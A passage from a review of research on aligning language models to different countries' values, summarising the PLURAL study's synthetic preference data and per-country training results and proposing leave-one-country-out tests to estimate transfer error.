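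*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covered more countries by reusing existing surveys. It took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, and matched each sample to the national population on sex, age and education. Language models then used each person's answers to write realistic requests, each with one response that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 synthetic comparisons.

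The researchers trained a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of five countries and compared its answers with the country's GLOBE scores, which Hynes and colleagues used in their culture index. Training reduced the error by 15.7 per cent for Japan and 27.7 per cent for India, with Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe in between. Telling the model which country the user came from reduced the error by 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

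People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared answers from the trained and untrained models, on prompts where the two differed most. They judged the trained model's answer more typical of their country's values 66 per cent of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not significant. They were not asked which answer they would want from an adviser. The five trained models preserved only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries, so much of the improvement may have come from a change that would suit all five.

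None of these three projects tests a transfer by holding out a country. OpenAI pooled its participants, the Community Alignment researchers studied what models could learn from different sets of responses, and Agarwal and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same country. Zhu and colleagues held out eight countries, but predicted answers to survey questions, not which responses users would prefer.

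Economists who fit a function to many studies routinely test it by leaving out one study, refitting the function and predicting the missing value. A developer could do the same with Community Alignment by training a reward model on four countries, predicting choices in the fifth, and repeating this for each country. Comparing the results with those of a model trained on all five would separate transfer error from the model's general inaccuracy. Five countries would give only a rough idea of how large transfer errors can be. The 20 countries in PLURAL would give a better one, though its comparisons are synthetic and real users might choose differently. The spread of the errors would provide an estimate of τ, which the developer needs to decide how many people to interview in the next country.
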